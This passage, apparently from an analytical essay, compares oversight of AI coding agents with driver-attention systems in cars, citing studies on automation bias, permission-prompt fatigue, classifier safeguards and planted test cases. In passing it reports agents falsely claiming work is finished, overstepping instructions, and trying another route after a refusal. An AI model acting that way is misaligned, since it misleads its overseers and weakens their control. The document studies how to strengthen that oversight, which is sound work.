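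Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting give it only limited support. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions show that users were following the work, but they don't show that users would catch a dangerous command.

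Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that care in reviewing code did not carry over to approving agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

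Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The findings rely on self-reports, but they cast some doubt on a law that relies partly on making overseers aware of their bias.

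### Checking without finding the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to the Volvo test track, an experiment in which 36 participants wore eye-tracking glasses while a coding agent helped them with six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. In one of these, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

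The participants had 71 usable attempts at tasks with hidden defects:

| What participants did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed another two defects in other ways, for a total of 28. If a log had recorded only whether the reviewer made an extra check, 92% of attempts would therefore have passed, although only 39% succeeded. The participants' confidence was no better a guide. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

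Gaze, heart rhythm and breathing did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, but time spent did. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for failed ones. Time therefore looks like a more useful measure than gaze, although part of the difference comes from fixing defects once they are found. If employers judged reviewers by time spent, reviewers could also leave the page open without reading it, much as drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

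People without a software background have similar trouble with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 such people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action let through 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

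Some of those actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and no real money was at stake. But about a third of the people who approved every action individually also let the assistant read private messages it did not need. Participants reported having a high level of control under every arrangement, including the one that blocked the least.

### Experts and wrong advice

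Reviewers may do worse with AI advice than alone. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, including 12 suggestions that were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

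Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI support. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 cases (7%) and corrected a mistake of their own in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI gave good advice, so it is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results.

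People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often. Making overseers more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject more correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

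The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. People who had to correct each figure they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Permission prompts have the same flaw as the correction task, since approving takes one click and refusing often means explaining what to do instead.

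### Four ideas from cars

Euro NCAP's balance principle limits a car's assistance score to its score for keeping the driver engaged. A similar rating for AI agents would require a more capable agent to do more to keep its overseer informed. There is a good case for this because Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

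But the extra engagement should not come from extra prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. The second can be less safe because the routine requests use up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be changes of mind rather than safety decisions, but they suggest that people read the plans. A more capable agent could therefore ask people to make fewer, larger decisions.

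An agent can stop more easily than a car when nobody responds, because an agent that needs approval is already waiting. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent returns to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, the process ends. The agent's behaviour triggers this stop, rather than a person's failure to respond, but it serves much the same purpose as a car's minimum risk manoeuvre.

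A sudden stop can still do damage. If an agent halts halfway through converting a customer database, half the records may be in a format that the company's software cannot read. To meet Article 14's requirement of a "safe state", the designers of a high-risk system might have to save a copy first, or divide the job into steps that each leave the database working.

The third idea, making the system more cautious when its overseer is inattentive, probably transfers best. A car can brake earlier for a distracted driver without knowing what distracted her. Similarly, after 50 prompts or a run of one-second approvals, an agent could postpone deletions and payments or refer them to a second person. A false alarm would only waste some time. The system would not need to track the reviewer's eyes, and eye tracking did not reliably identify good oversight in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

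For this to work, the software has to identify which actions are hard to reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, so an agent should not treat it as a reason to ask less often. In Anthropic's February analysis, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, or about four in every 500, which is few enough that a tired reviewer could still examine them properly.

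Another way to deal with an inattentive overseer is to rely on her less. In Anthropic's experiment, human review added almost nothing to the classifier. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. However, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

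Withdrawing autonomy after repeated disengagement works less well for AI agents than for cars. A driver who loses her assistance has to steer, which gives her a strong reason to look at the road, but a developer whose agent loses its autonomy just gets more of the permission prompts she was already handling badly. It would be better to end the session, pass the reviewing to a colleague, or stop her approving certain kinds of action for a while. The employer also needs a fair reason for doing this, such as her repeatedly missing dangerous requests. A high approval rate is not a fair reason, since a good reviewer of a good agent would also approve most requests.

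### Planted cases

Airports already test their security officers this way. Software adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags and records how many each officer detects. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) gives two reasons for the practice. People become less likely to report something they almost never encounter, and without planted threats, officers would hardly ever learn how well they were doing. At many airports under EU rules, officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

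At the European airport in the study, officers detected 88% of planted threats. But when 51 of them rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about 34% to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in trays and 8% of those projected onto bags. If officers learn to spot the flaws, the detection rate will overstate how well they would find a real weapon. The study measured how realistic the images looked, so it does not show how much planting threats improves security.

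Planted cases would be easier to use with AI agents than with drivers. Projecting a pedestrian onto a windscreen at 110 km/h could cause a crash, but software can show a reviewer a dangerous command that never runs, as Anthropic's experiment did. The reviewer could learn the answer at once, and the result would be direct evidence of whether she understood the request. A missed case would also give her employer a better reason to restrict her approvals than any gaze-tracking data could.

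The cases have to resemble real failures, though. Commands that delete everything are easy to write, but reviewers who practise on them may still overlook a billing program that mishandles refunds. Someone also has to keep inventing new cases, because reviewers will learn to recognise the old ones.

Judging an individual reviewer takes many cases. If she catches 16 out of 20 cases, her measured rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. More cases would narrow that range but take more of her attention. An organisation could instead pool results across reviewers to find out whether its review process works, without ranking the people in it.

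The frequency of planted cases may also matter because alertness may fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. But if alertness fades that quickly, an occasional planted case would measure people's attention without doing much to improve it.

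### Where the comparison breaks down

A driver can see the road for herself, but someone overseeing an AI agent often has to rely on what the agent shows her, which may be a command or a summary of its own work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken.

Even a live view of an agent may not be enough for effective oversight. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Supervision helped people avoid the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, but they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed quick changes.

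The hazards also differ in familiarity. Any licensed driver recognises a stationary lorry, even if she does not expect to brake for it, but recognising that a program mishandles refunds takes programming knowledge. Beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 17% of the hidden defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is unsurprising. An agent can produce work for people who could not have done it themselves and may not be able to check it.

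Intervening once may not be enough to stop an AI agent either. A car slows down when the driver brakes, but *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that when a developer refuses an agent's request, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. The developer then has to recognise the second attempt, which may look quite different from the first.

Agents can also work for much longer than anyone can watch them. Between autumn 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. By August, the self-driving company Nuro was running research agents overnight, and engineers reviewed the results in the morning. Monitoring those engineers' attention overnight would be pointless, since they were presumably asleep. A driver using an ALKS may also look away, but must remain available to take over during the trip.

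For work like this, people have to exercise control before the agent starts and after it finishes. Calvert describes "boxed autonomy", an approach from the debate on autonomous weapons in which a person limits where and how a system can operate. For a coding agent, the box might be a copy of the project with no passwords or live customer data in it. Developers seem to want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for bounded, observable or reversible agents.

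A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but someone still has to decide whether to use the agent's output. In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.
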